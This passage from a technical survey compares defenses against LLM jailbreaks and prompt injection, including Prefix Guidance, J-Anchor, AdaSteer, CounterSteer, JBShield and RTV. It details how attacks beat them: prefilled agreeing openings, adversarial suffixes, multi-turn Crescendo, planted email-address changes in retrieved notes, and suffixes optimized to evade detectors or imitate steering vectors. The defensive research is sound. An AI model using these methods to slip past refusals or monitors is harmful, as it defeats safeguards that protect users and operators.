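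|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 98% | 2% | 30% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 86% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| ReNeLLM | 100% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 94.4% | 12.8% | 8.8% | 0.8% |

On Guanaco, the average fell from 89.6% to 16%. On Llama 2, a plain reminder to behave responsibly matched Prefix Guidance's average of 0.8%, but on Vicuna it left the average at 71.2%. As with PAT, the more elaborate defense helped mainly on the model that refused less to begin with.

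The success rates overstate the defense's effect, because the scoring counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. On Vicuna, the forced opening contains that phrase, so every reply that keeps the opening counts as a refusal, whatever comes after it. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Vicuna's average fell from 4.40 to 1.36, so most of its refusals were probably real. But on Guanaco, DeepInception's success rate fell from 100% to 12%, while the average rating fell only from 4.26 to 3.18. Even if every successful attack had scored a 5, the replies counted as refusals would have averaged about 2.9.

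None of the attacks was designed to defeat Prefix Guidance. Zhao and colleagues reused prompts from earlier studies, including ReNeLLM prompts that other researchers had prepared against Claude 2. The ReNeLLM prompts still succeeded 54% of the time on Vicuna. An attacker who knew the design would need a prompt that makes the model give a harmless-sounding excuse after the forced refusal and then comply when it answers afresh. The second step is an ordinary jailbreak, and the experiments don't show how much difficulty the first would add.

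### When the attacker can write the opening

Someone who runs an open-weight model can replace the refusal that Prefix Guidance puts at the start of a reply with an agreeing opening. Struppek and colleagues found that, within most model families, large models were about as vulnerable to prefilling as small ones.

Some companies have also let customers write the opening of a reply on hosted models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was current, Anthropic's documentation showed developers how to start a reply with "Hello, my name is" and have Claude continue it. This helps keep replies in a fixed format, but it also lets an attacker write the opening directly.

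A company that lets customers set the first words of the reply could still use Prefix Guidance, because the test needs only the request. The server could run the test with its own refusal opening, then add the customer's opening only if the request passed. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this, but it shows that a defender who controls the order of steps doesn't need to be the only one who can write in a channel.

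The company could also withdraw the feature. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for agent-building software, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling. Withdrawing the feature stops customers from setting the opening directly, but it does not protect models that people have already downloaded. Attackers can also still influence the opening through the prompt, for example with adversarial suffixes.

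Models that reason before answering have an extra chance to detect a harmful request, but an attacker who controls the reply may be able to skip the reasoning. When Struppek and colleagues put their openings into the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the attacks worked on 25% of requests, even with every strategy available. When they left the reasoning empty and wrote the start of the final answer instead, the attacks worked on at least 99%.

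Setting the first words of the reply might also defeat Answer-Then-Check, a method from *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A model is trained to draft a summary of its answer, check the draft against safety policies, and only then reply. The idea is that harmful intent is easier to recognize in an answer than in a disguised request. But the model writes the draft and the check as part of its output, so an attacker who sets the start of that output could presumably make the model skip both.

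### Training on harmful openings

Qi and colleagues tried to make refusal less dependent on the first few words. They trained Llama 2 7B on examples that join a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. For these examples, training minimizes

−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the refusal. In half of the cases k was zero, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. They used only 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary ones to keep the model useful.

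After the training, forcing the first 5 tokens of the reply succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and forcing the first 40 succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The training helped less against adversarial suffixes, whose success rate on one set of requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. In a comparison of general usefulness, the model's answers beat an older model's 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%.

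An attacker can respond by writing a longer opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training against 500-token openings, and the model refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Further training also weakened the defense. With 100-token openings, only 50 steps of training on ordinary instructions cut the refusal rate from 90% to 10%, so a customer who fine-tuned the model for a harmless purpose could remove the defense by accident.

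### Checking again partway through the reply

Zhang and colleagues propose Any-Depth Alignment, a defense that works at any point in the reply. During safety training, refusals repeatedly come right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so this marker becomes closely tied to the model's judgment about whether to refuse. The defense reinserts the marker at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, in a temporary copy of the conversation.

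In one version of the method, the model then writes up to 20 tokens in the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the real reply. The other version uses a simple classifier on the model's activations at the inserted marker to detect whether the reply is harmful, without generating any text.

A longer harmful opening gives this check more evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that activations at the inserted marker separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the replies grew. With 500-token openings, undefended Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time. It refused 79% to 94% of the time with the version of the defense that lets the model write, and at least 99.7% with the classifier version. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening without the re-inserted marker, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500 tokens.

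The classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, but some harmful text may reach the user before the next check. It also needs access to activations, which many hosted services don't provide to outside developers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs the model can switch the checks off.

### Restoring refusal inside the model

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied what a forced opening changes inside small open models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, opening the reply with "Sure, here is" cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The model processed the request before it reached those words, so they couldn't alter its internal record of the request. A classifier reading that record rated the requests the model answered no less harmful than the ones it refused.

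Kwon then measured the model's average activations early in the reply, with and without the forced opening, and added the difference back during an attack:

d = average(h without the forced opening) − average(h with it)

This is the usual way to compute a steering vector, except that both averages come from replies to the same harmful requests. Kwon computed d from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others. Adding d over the first half of the reply brought refusal back to 74%, while adding a random vector of the same size restored no refusals. Adding d over the whole reply worked about as well (78%), but adding it only at the first token restored 13%. On a second small model, Phi-3-mini, refusal returned to 69%. With the same opening in place, adding d raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

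In another of Kwon's experiments, blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the forced opening words reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in a base model with no safety training. This suggests that forced openings work mainly through a model's general tendency to continue what it has started. A forced refusal presumably relies on the same tendency.

These experiments were designed to explain the attack and didn't include an attacker who adapts. Most used small models. On a 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention didn't clearly restore refusals.

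Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, turned a similar idea into a defense. J-Anchor measures two signals at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model reads any forced words. One signal tracks refusal, using words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other tracks harmfulness, using words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both come from a method that estimates which words an internal state makes more likely later on. J-Anchor scales the signals so that zero is the average for ordinary requests and one unit is one standard deviation.

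A gate switches the defense on if the larger of the two signals, averaged over three layers, exceeds 0.75. The software then sets a target for the refusal signal:

target = ρ × max(refusal, harmfulness)

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. If the refusal signal starts at 2, harmfulness starts at 3, and ρ is 2, the target is 6. If the forced words then reduce the refusal signal to 1, J-Anchor adds enough of the refusal direction to make up the missing 5 units. It does this at every forced token, and steps in again if the signal falls below its starting value while the model is writing freely. (The real system tracks several refusal directions in this way.)

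In successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal signal fell from 1.57 to 0.72 during the forced opening, leaving a weakened signal to restore, while the harmfulness signal fell only from 1.55 to 1.30. The gate matters for ordinary use because, without it, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 87% to 43% on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

But a low attack success rate doesn't prove that a defense has restored refusal. On Gemma 4, pushing the activations in random directions was almost as effective as J-Anchor, reducing the attack success rate to 0.3%. Kwon similarly found that replacing the activations at the start of the reply restored every refusal, whether the replacements came from harmful or harmless requests. In both cases, disrupting the forced continuation was enough to stop the attack.

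### How the remedies compare

Yang and colleagues tested several of these defenses on the same 313 harmful requests, using a short agreeing opening and then 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama 3.1 8B, 500 tokens | Qwen3.5 4B, short | Qwen3.5 4B, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 77.3% | 91.7% |
| Training on harmful openings | 0.3% | 60.1% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
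| Re-inserted marker, model writes | 1.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Re-inserted marker, classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

Every defense stopped nearly all of the short openings. Training on harmful openings failed against most of the long ones on Llama but did much better on Qwen, so the length of opening it can stop varies between models. J-Anchor was weaker on another model, Qwen3 8B, where the long openings succeeded 11.5% of the time.

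The evidence is less clear on how often these defenses refuse harmless requests. On Llama, according to one automated judge, the version of Any-Depth Alignment in which the model generates text refused 40.8% of harmless questions that sound risky, compared with 7.6% for the undefended model. According to a second judge, the rates were 11.6% and 6.8%. J-Anchor's rate was within half a percentage point of the undefended model's according to both judges.

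Yang and colleagues prepared all of these openings in advance, so the table shows only how the defenses handle static attacks. A defense that does well in it may still fail against an attacker who adapts. At most 4.2% of the attacks in the table beat Circuit Breakers, but the trained attacker of Nasr and colleagues had beaten it on every request in a different test.

Yang and colleagues ran one attack that adapts to J-Anchor. In Crescendo, a second model leads the conversation toward a harmful request over up to ten turns, adjusting its approach based on the target's replies. Combined with a 500-token opening, it succeeded in 89 of 100 conversations with undefended Qwen3.5 and in 14 of 100 when J-Anchor defended the model. The gate switched on in 84 of the defended conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful reply. The other 13 harmful replies came from the 16 conversations in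 which the gate never switched on.

So attackers mostly succeeded by avoiding detection, and rarely overcame the restored refusal. This is a weakness of the gate that any filter might share, not a result of the attack technique that J-Anchor reverses. The user's text can lower the gate's reading, but a forced opening can't, because the gate takes its reading before the model reaches those words. Crescendo adapted to the model's replies but didn't target the gate. The other prompts in the study were optimized on the undefended model, and those from PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time without a forced opening. An attacker who searched for wording that the gate doesn't detect would probably do better, as Derya and Sunar did against JBShield once they optimized their attack to lower one of its scores.

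## Steering vectors under attack through text and through activations

J-Anchor steers only when its gate detects a harmful request. Some other steering defenses adjust the strength for each input or edit the activations every time, so they don't depend on a single on-off decision. An attacker with access to the activations can still cancel the edit, but it is harder to predict how well the edit will resist attacks that use only text.

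### Fitting a vector and choosing its strength

AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength, steers with a vector called the rejection direction. This vector is the average activations for harmful requests the model refused minus the average for those it answered. Because all the requests are harmful, the difference should reflect the decision to refuse more than the topic. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues did, can mix the decision with the topic.

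The simplest defense adds the same amount of this vector to every input. Zhao and colleagues, who developed AdaSteer, point out that different jailbreaks need different amounts, and that a strong enough dose for the hardest ones makes the model refuse harmless requests. They measured how far each input lies along the rejection direction r, starting from the average harmful request that the model answered:

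p = (h − average(h for answered harmful requests)) · r

Jailbreaks with lower values of p needed more steering before the model refused them. The relationship was close to a straight line, so AdaSteer sets the strength by

λ = wp + b

With invented values of w = −2 and b = 1, an input at p = −1 would get a strength of 3 and one at p = −3 would get 7. Harmless requests can also have low values of p, so AdaSteer adds a second vector that offsets the first, with a strength that depends on a separate measurement of how harmless the request looks.

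Zhao and colleagues tested this against seven existing kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate fell from 58.6% to 8.3% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 69.7% to 14.1% on Gemma 2 9B. The share of harmless but risky-sounding questions that the models answered rose from 86.3% to 92.8% for Gemma and fell from 95.0% to 91.1% for Qwen.

Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, later defeated AdaSteer on three models using access to their activations. They argue that steering acts as a small adapter, an add-on that slightly changes what a model computes. If so, a steering defense is unlikely to do better than retraining the model against an attacker who also steers. The cancellation worked out at the start supports their argument, because λ dropped out whatever its value, so choosing it separately for each input doesn't prevent the cancellation.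 But the argument doesn't apply to an attacker who can't access the activations.

### How CounterSteer finds its direction

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a steering defense mainly against attackers who can write only in the data an agent retrieves. The defense is designed to stop prompt injection, so it doesn't push the model toward refusal. It looks for a direction that makes the model treat text as an instruction to follow, and subtracts that direction from the model's activations on whatever the agent's tools return.

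The recipe has five steps, which the defender repeats for each model:

1. Build sets of agent tasks that match except for one feature of a planted instruction, such as how much authority it claims, and record whether the model obeys. In some tasks, the surrounding text tells the model to follow the instructions it finds.
2. Average the activations over the planted text, separately for instructions the model followed and instructions it resisted. The difference between the averages is a candidate direction.
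3. Check whether separate parts of the data produce similar directions, and whether the direction still separates the two groups at a level of claimed authority left out of the fitting.
4. Subtract the direction during new attacks, which should make the model obey less often, and then add it, which should make the model obey more often. The model must keep doing its tasks in both cases.
5. Refit the direction on the full set of examples, then choose the layers to edit and the dose.

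The fourth step removes directions that are only correlated with obedience. One candidate separated attacks from other text cleanly and might have served as a detector, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. Russinovich concludes that this direction reflected the model's decision but did not cause it.

The direction chosen for Llama 3.1 8B clearly passed the fourth step: adding it raised the success rate of injections from 13.5% to 55.8%. On Gemma 4 31B, only half of the step was possible, because injections already succeeded every time and adding the direction couldn't raise the rate. The direction for GLM-4.5-Air varied a lot between parts of the data, but it passed the causal test and Russinovich kept it.

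### The edit on retrieved text

At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activation h of every token in a tool's output with

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, scaled to length one, α is the dose, σ measures how much the activations normally vary along d, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The division and multiplication restore the original length, so the edit changes only the activation's direction. For example, if an activation were (3, 4) and the edit subtracted 3 from the first number, the result would be (0, 4), and restoring the original length of 5 would give (0, 5).

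The defense edits the activations of retrieved text, and only while the model is reading the prompt. It doesn't edit the activations of the system prompt, the user's message or the model's own words, although those words depend on the edited text. Because it edits all retrieved text in the same way, it doesn't have to identify the malicious sentence, and an attacker has no detector to avoid. But the strength of the edit is fixed, and an instruction that affects the model strongly enough, or in some other way, can still get past it.

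The table shows attack success rates on 180 AgentDojo cases with fixed injections and then under AutoDojo, the attack by Ma and colleagues that rewrites each injection over six rounds. The middle column gives the number of ordinary tasks completed with the defense as a share of those completed without it.

| Model | Fixed, no defense | Fixed, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks kept | Adaptive, no defense | Adaptive, CounterSteer |
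|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% | 73.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 37.7% | 30.7% |

On gpt-oss-20b, every fixed attack that still worked occurred in a task where the user had told the agent to act on instructions in the retrieved content. CounterSteer isn't meant to stop those attacks. No attack succeeded in the 141 cases without such a request.

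CounterSteer did well against adaptive attacks on the first two models but poorly on Llama, where it prevented less than a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Llama is also a weak test of how the defense affects usefulness, because it could complete only 13 to 15 of the 56 ordinary tasks without a defense. Gemma and GLM had no adaptive test.

On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo's starting texts alone succeeded against CounterSteer 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of rewriting added less than 3 percentage points. The same attacker succeeded much more often against prompting defenses, at 48.9% for Prompt Sandwiching and 58.5% for Spotlighting. A version of SecAlign trained on gpt-oss-20b held the rate to 16.0%, slightly better than CounterSteer, but it requires changing the model's weights. AGRI, which makes the model reason about a suspected injection when a classifier detects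 one, held the rate to 14.3% but preserved only 78% of performance on ordinary tasks. On Qwen, AGRI preserved all of that performance, but 41.1% of the attacks succeeded.

### Attackers who hold the exact vector

Most of the other attacks on CounterSteer targeted gpt-oss-20b and gave the attacker progressively more information. In the simplest attack, the attacker saw only the model's output and tried 24 wordings for each case, varying how much authority the instruction claimed and whose voice it used. When the goal was to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice, at least one wording worked in 3 of 18 cases, and only 0.7% of individual attempts succeeded. The wordings came from the set that Russinovich had used to fit the direction, so the search mostly tested the defense on inputs like those used to build it.

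A better-informed attacker could follow the published method to build a copy of the defense. Russinovich did this and got a direction almost the same as the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.975, where 1 means identical. Suffixes optimized with gradients through the copy failed against the real defense in all 12 cases but worked on the undefended model in 5 of the 12.

In the strongest version, the attacker had the exact vector and dose and could compute gradients through the defended model. The optimized suffixes succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, which suggests that CounterSteer doesn't depend on keeping its vector secret. However, the search may have been weak. It had only one starting point per case, and on the undefended model the same suffixes worked in 22 cases, compared with 26 for injections without a suffix.

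Russinovich also looked for a way to weaken the edit. Because the edit subtracts a fixed amount, it changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one. In the two-number example, an activation ten times as long, (30, 40), would become about (28, 41), which points in nearly the same direction. An attacker who could lengthen the activations of the planted instruction would therefore weaken the edit's effect on them.

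The defense has little margin. Making the activations 25% longer has the same effect as cutting the dose by a fifth, which raised the success rate of one kind of attack from 9.6% to 59.6%. But in tests of 14 ways to alter the text, the largest increase in length was 0.6%. Russinovich didn't test an attack that searches for instructions whose activations contain little of the direction to begin with.

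The clearest result came from replaying attacks that human participants had written for an earlier contest. These attacks succeeded in 128 of 2,052 cases on the undefended model and in none with CounterSteer. But the participants wrote them to beat other models and defenses, so they are static attacks here.

### Why parameter manipulation gets through

In *parameter manipulation*, the agent calls the right tool but fills in a detail the attacker chose. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to a colleague, and a retrieved note gives the attacker's address as the colleague's new one. The agent then emails the report to the attacker.

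CounterSteer seemed to handle such attacks when their wording was fixed in advance. Across a set of web pages, the attacks' success rate fell from 96.2% to 3.8% on Gemma and from 80.8% to 1.9% on GLM. But when Russinovich ran the 24-wording search on gpt-oss-20b, at least one wording worked in 13 of 18 cases, compared with 3 of 18 when the attacker wanted a different tool call. Mild corrections worked as well as the most forceful wordings.

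| Defense on gpt-oss-20b | Cases where any wording worked | Individual attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CachePrune removes parts of the model's stored record of the prompt that are linked to following instructions. CounterSteer did better than the other defenses that don't change the model's weights, but an attacker with 24 tries would usually succeed against it. SecAlign did far better than any of them, although its training had included the same kinds of wording that the search used.

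One explanation is that a mild correction may not read like an order, while CounterSteer's direction comes largely from instructions that claim authority. CounterSteer reduced the success of attacks written in that style by 65% to 79%, but reduced the success of bare instructions by only 34%.

When the model decides to adopt the attacker's value may also matter. Russinovich trained simple classifiers to predict this decision from the model's activations. On the planted text, they scored 0.527, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model was writing the value into the tool call, they scored between 0.824 and 0.903. In typical successful attacks, the model quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning, then used the value about 1,300 characters into its reply. CounterSteer edits the retrieved text, so it doesn't act on the reasoning through which the value reaches the tool call.

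With steering during the reply, at the greatest strength that left the model able to do its tasks, attacks succeeded in 4 of 65 cases instead of 5, and the search still found a working wording in 11 of 18. The measurements suggest that no fixed vector of this kind will be enough, but they don't prove that the model decides only while writing, because simple classifiers could have missed an earlier decision. Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with software that checks where an argument came from before a tool can use it.

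Russinovich also ran the gradient search with the exact vector for parameter manipulation, and it succeeded in only 1 of 52 cases, one where a plain injection had already worked. *CounterSteer* doesn't count this as robustness, because the search optimized the suffixes for a reply that made the tool call immediately. In all 306 real compromises that Russinovich examined, the model reasoned before making the call. The suffixes made attacks less effective even on the undefended model, where plain injections worked in 38 cases and the optimized versions in 28.

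Russinovich then changed the search so that the model could reason first. This version again recorded one success in 52 cases, but that success was a scoring error. The search had stalled in the other 51 cases, so this result is also weak evidence about the defense. The cruder search with 24 wordings had already found working attacks.

### Side effects on ordinary text

CounterSteer edits every retrieved document, including harmless ones, and the edit can affect more than obedience. Russinovich gave gpt-oss-20b standard test questions as though a tool had returned them. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 91.2%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 81.0% to 70.2%, and the share of tasks in which the model followed detailed instructions fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. The drop in instruction-following is understandable, since the instructions were inside text that the model was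 supposed to stop treating as instructions. Oddly, multiple-choice accuracy fell only when the correct answer wasn't first in the list, by 9 to 12 points.

These tests are harsher than most real use, because an agent doesn't usually receive exam questions from its tools. They matter more for an agent that has to compare several options in a retrieved document. On ordinary agent tasks, gpt-oss-20b failed eight because of the defense, but three of those failed only because the model typed a different kind of space character and the checker rejected it. The 94.4% in the table is corrected for such characters, and the uncorrected figure is 85.2%.

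Much of the drop in performance on ordinary tasks seems to come from disturbing the activations at all. In an earlier run with shorter replies, the fitted direction reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 14.5 percentage points, while two random directions of the same size reduced it by 21.8 and 27.3 points. Choosing a better direction might therefore not help much, and a defender who wants fewer side effects probably has to steer less strongly and accept weaker protection.

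Random directions also stopped some attacks, as they did for J-Anchor on Gemma 4. On the examples used for fitting, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 47.7% across the random directions Russinovich tried. In a separate test, the rate was 2.6% with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a matched random one. So the fitted direction adds protection beyond what a random one gives, but some of CounterSteer's protection may come from general disruption.

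Steering that is too weak can also leave a model easier to attack than no steering at all. On gpt-oss-20b, parameter manipulation succeeded 92.3% of the time with very weak steering, compared with 80.8% with no defense, so a developer who weakens the steering to preserve usefulness could make the model more vulnerable.

### Conflicting demands on the attacker

A defense can hold even against an attacker who knows everything about it if it works by putting the attacker's aims in conflict. A planted sentence has to act as an instruction to make an agent call a new tool, and CounterSteer weakens sentences that act as instructions. An attacker who wants to change an email address can avoid the conflict, because the planted sentence can pass as information. JBShield and the detector that Derya and Sunar built to replace it offer a second comparison, for jailbreaks.

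Derya and Sunar's attacks on JBShield, whose developers had reported 0%, succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings. They got there by trying each half of the attacker's problem separately:

| What the search tried to do | Success against JBShield's detector |
|---|---|
| Weaken refusal | 1.0% to 6.1% |
| Lower the "toxic" score | 50.0% |
| Weaken refusal and lower the "toxic" score | 40.6% to 53.4% |

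The detector nearly always caught suffixes designed only to weaken refusal. Suffixes designed only to lower the "toxic" score all got past the detector, but half of them didn't produce a harmful reply. Combining the two goals usually worked about as well as lowering the score alone, and slightly better in its best setting.

When the attacker's search lowered JBShield's "toxic" score, the score for signs of a jailbreak rose, and it stayed above its threshold for every suffix from the combined search. But JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are high, so the attacker could ignore the jailbreak score. A rule that flagged prompts when either score was high would have caught all of these suffixes, though an attacker who knew the rule would have run a different search.

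JBShield also has a steering stage, which adds the "toxic" direction when the first ("toxic") score is high and subtracts the jailbreak direction when the second is high. With this stage in place, the attacks succeeded 23.5% to 30.7% of the time. The low "toxic" score that got them past the detector also kept the first correction from switching on for almost every suffix, which left only the second.

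### A detector with fewer ways out

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures alignment with the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f. The defender also computes the average list μ for a group of known prompts and a table Σ of how the numbers normally vary together. RTV then calculates the prompt's distance from the group:

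distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This distance accounts for how readings normally relate to each other. If two readings usually rise and fall together, a prompt with one high and one low counts as far away, even if neither is unusual on its own.

RTV measures a prompt's distance from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of openly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if both distances exceed a threshold. Jailbreaks tend to resemble neither group. Openly harmful prompts can pass because the model usually refuses them anyway. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 suffix attacks that Derya and Sunar had built against JBShield, and it needed no examples of jailbreaks to do so.

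The 7% attack success rate against RTV comes from the better of two attacks that Derya and Sunar optimized against it. The searches averaged 514.5 rounds, thirteen times the average of 39.6 against JBShield. The RTV average includes all the failed searches, most of which ran to the limit of 600 rounds. The successful ones averaged 181 rounds, less than five times the JBShield average.

The attacker could nearly always stop the model from refusing, but seldom with a prompt that also passed as ordinary. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict at layer 18, where they say weakening refusal moves a prompt away from the harmless group. This is puzzling, because a weaker refusal signal should make a prompt look more harmless. Their measurements fit a conflict between layers better. At layer 18, the suffixes moved the readings to between those of harmful and harmless prompts, but by layer 32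 the readings had moved back toward those of harmful prompts. The later layers may still detect the harmful request because it remains in the prompt. If so, the attacker would have to control all 15 readings at once and still get a harmful answer.

A sign error may also have weakened the attack. One term in its objective was supposed to move a prompt toward the harmless group. As printed, the term gets smaller as the distance from that group grows, so minimizing it would move the prompt away and make detection easier. This may only be a misprint, but Derya and Sunar tried five weights for the term and found that the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term hindered the attack. If the code matches the printed formula, an attack with the correct sign could do better than 7%.

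An attacker might not need to optimize against RTV. It detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR, which are written in ordinary language, and 72% of prompts from AutoDAN. JBShield detected 77% and 97%, though its developers calibrated it separately on examples of each attack. These figures aren't attack success rates, because an undetected prompt doesn't necessarily get a harmful answer. But the 7% measures resistance to one family of suffix attacks on one model, and fluent jailbreaks look like an easier way to get past RTV.

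### Text that imitates a vector

Attackers who can only write text can't add a vector to the activations, but they may be able to find text that has nearly the same effect. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) tested this on small open models. Akar first added a steering vector and recorded the resulting activations at the marker tokens just before the reply. Akar then removed the vector and searched for a text suffix that would bring the activations at those tokens as close as possible to the recorded ones.

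The imitation worked well for a vector that makes a model answer English questions in German. On Gemma 2 2B, the vector produced German answers to 90% of 30 questions, and the suffixes designed to match the activations did so for 86.7%. Suffixes from an ordinary search, which aimed for a German opening phrase, did so for only 36.7%.

Akar also trained a single suffix on 20 questions. It produced German answers to 73.3% of new questions on the same model, but worked only 5% of the time on the larger Gemma 2 9B. When another language model rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, the final version worked on 96.7% of new questions on the original model and all of them on the larger one. A suffix that imitates a vector therefore doesn't have to look like a string of random characters, so filters that look for unnatural text may miss it.

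Imitating a vector that weakens refusal was harder. The vector itself led Gemma 2 2B to give harmful answers to 11 of 22 requests, compared with 6 for the suffixes. Counting only replies without a refusal phrase puts the suffixes ahead, at 90.9% against 81.8% for the vector. Many replies evidently neither refused nor gave a harmful answer. On Qwen3 1.7B, the ordinary search succeeded on 11 requests, slightly more than the imitation's 9.

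This weakens the separation between channels but doesn't remove it. An attacker who writes only text can sometimes reproduce much of a vector's effect, but how much depends on the behavior, and the match for refusal was only partial. Akar's models also had no defensive vector. To cancel one, a suffix would have to produce roughly the opposite change while the software kept adding the vector, and these experiments don't show whether that is possible. The closest evidence is the attack on CounterSteer with the exact vector. That attack rarely succeeded, but it searched for a particular output rather than for matching activations.

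## Adversarial training and the attacks generated during it

Adversarial training uses attacks only while the model is learning. The finished model has no added part for an attacker to cancel, whereas a steering vector has to stay in place during the attack. Adversarial training also draws on attacks more directly than a shield prompt or a steering vector does, because the attacks themselves are the training examples. It still held up better than nearly all other defenses on image classifiers, which is evidence against the idea that defenses inherit fragility from the attacks they were built from.

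### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attack and defense as two halves of one problem. Write θ for a classifier's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The attacker can add any change δ from a permitted set S, such as all changes that shift no pixel by more than 8 of its 256 brightness levels. Training then aims to

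minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization attacks the current classifier, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand that attack. If the loss is small at the inner maximum, no permitted change to the input can fool the classifier.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts from a random permitted change and repeats the step

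δ ← clip( δ + α × sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, α is the size of the move, and "clip" pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. For small color photographs, the training used 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each. It ran a new search every time an image came up, so the attacks always fitted the current classifier.

A search like this could miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches found many different changes, but their losses were very similar. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find anything much worse.

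Under the strongest attacks tested, the adversarially trained classifiers labeled 89.3% of handwritten digits and 45.8% of photographs correctly. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. The photograph classifier labeled 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.2% for a similar network after ordinary training.

### Why weak and precomputed attacks taught too little

Earlier researchers had used a single-step attack, which takes less computation and moves every pixel by the full allowance at once. It produces a narrow range of changes, and a network can learn to recognize those without becoming resistant to others. When Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks with a large allowance, the networks did poorly on ordinary images and showed no resistance to PGD.

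Another shortcut is to prepare some of the attacks in advance. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, discuss a method that attacks one network, stores the results, and adds them to a second network's training along with one-step attacks. The second network classified 16% of attacked photographs correctly, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' method under the same limit on changes. The stored attacks target the first network's weaknesses, but a real attacker searches for the second network's own weaknesses.

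Generating attacks during training isn't enough if the search for them is poor. One defense, thermometer encoding, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, which makes gradients hard to follow. Its developers wrote a search that could handle the encoding, trained a network on the attacks it found, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

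### What survived in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradients an attacker would follow, and the new attacks beat six of these completely and one partly. The claims made for the other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up, although those for the one that used precomputed attacks were modest.

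On the same photographs and with the same 8-level limit, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, while four defenses that relied on hidden gradients kept between 0% and 9%. Inherited fragility predicts that those four should have done better against the same attacker, because they weren't built from an attack.

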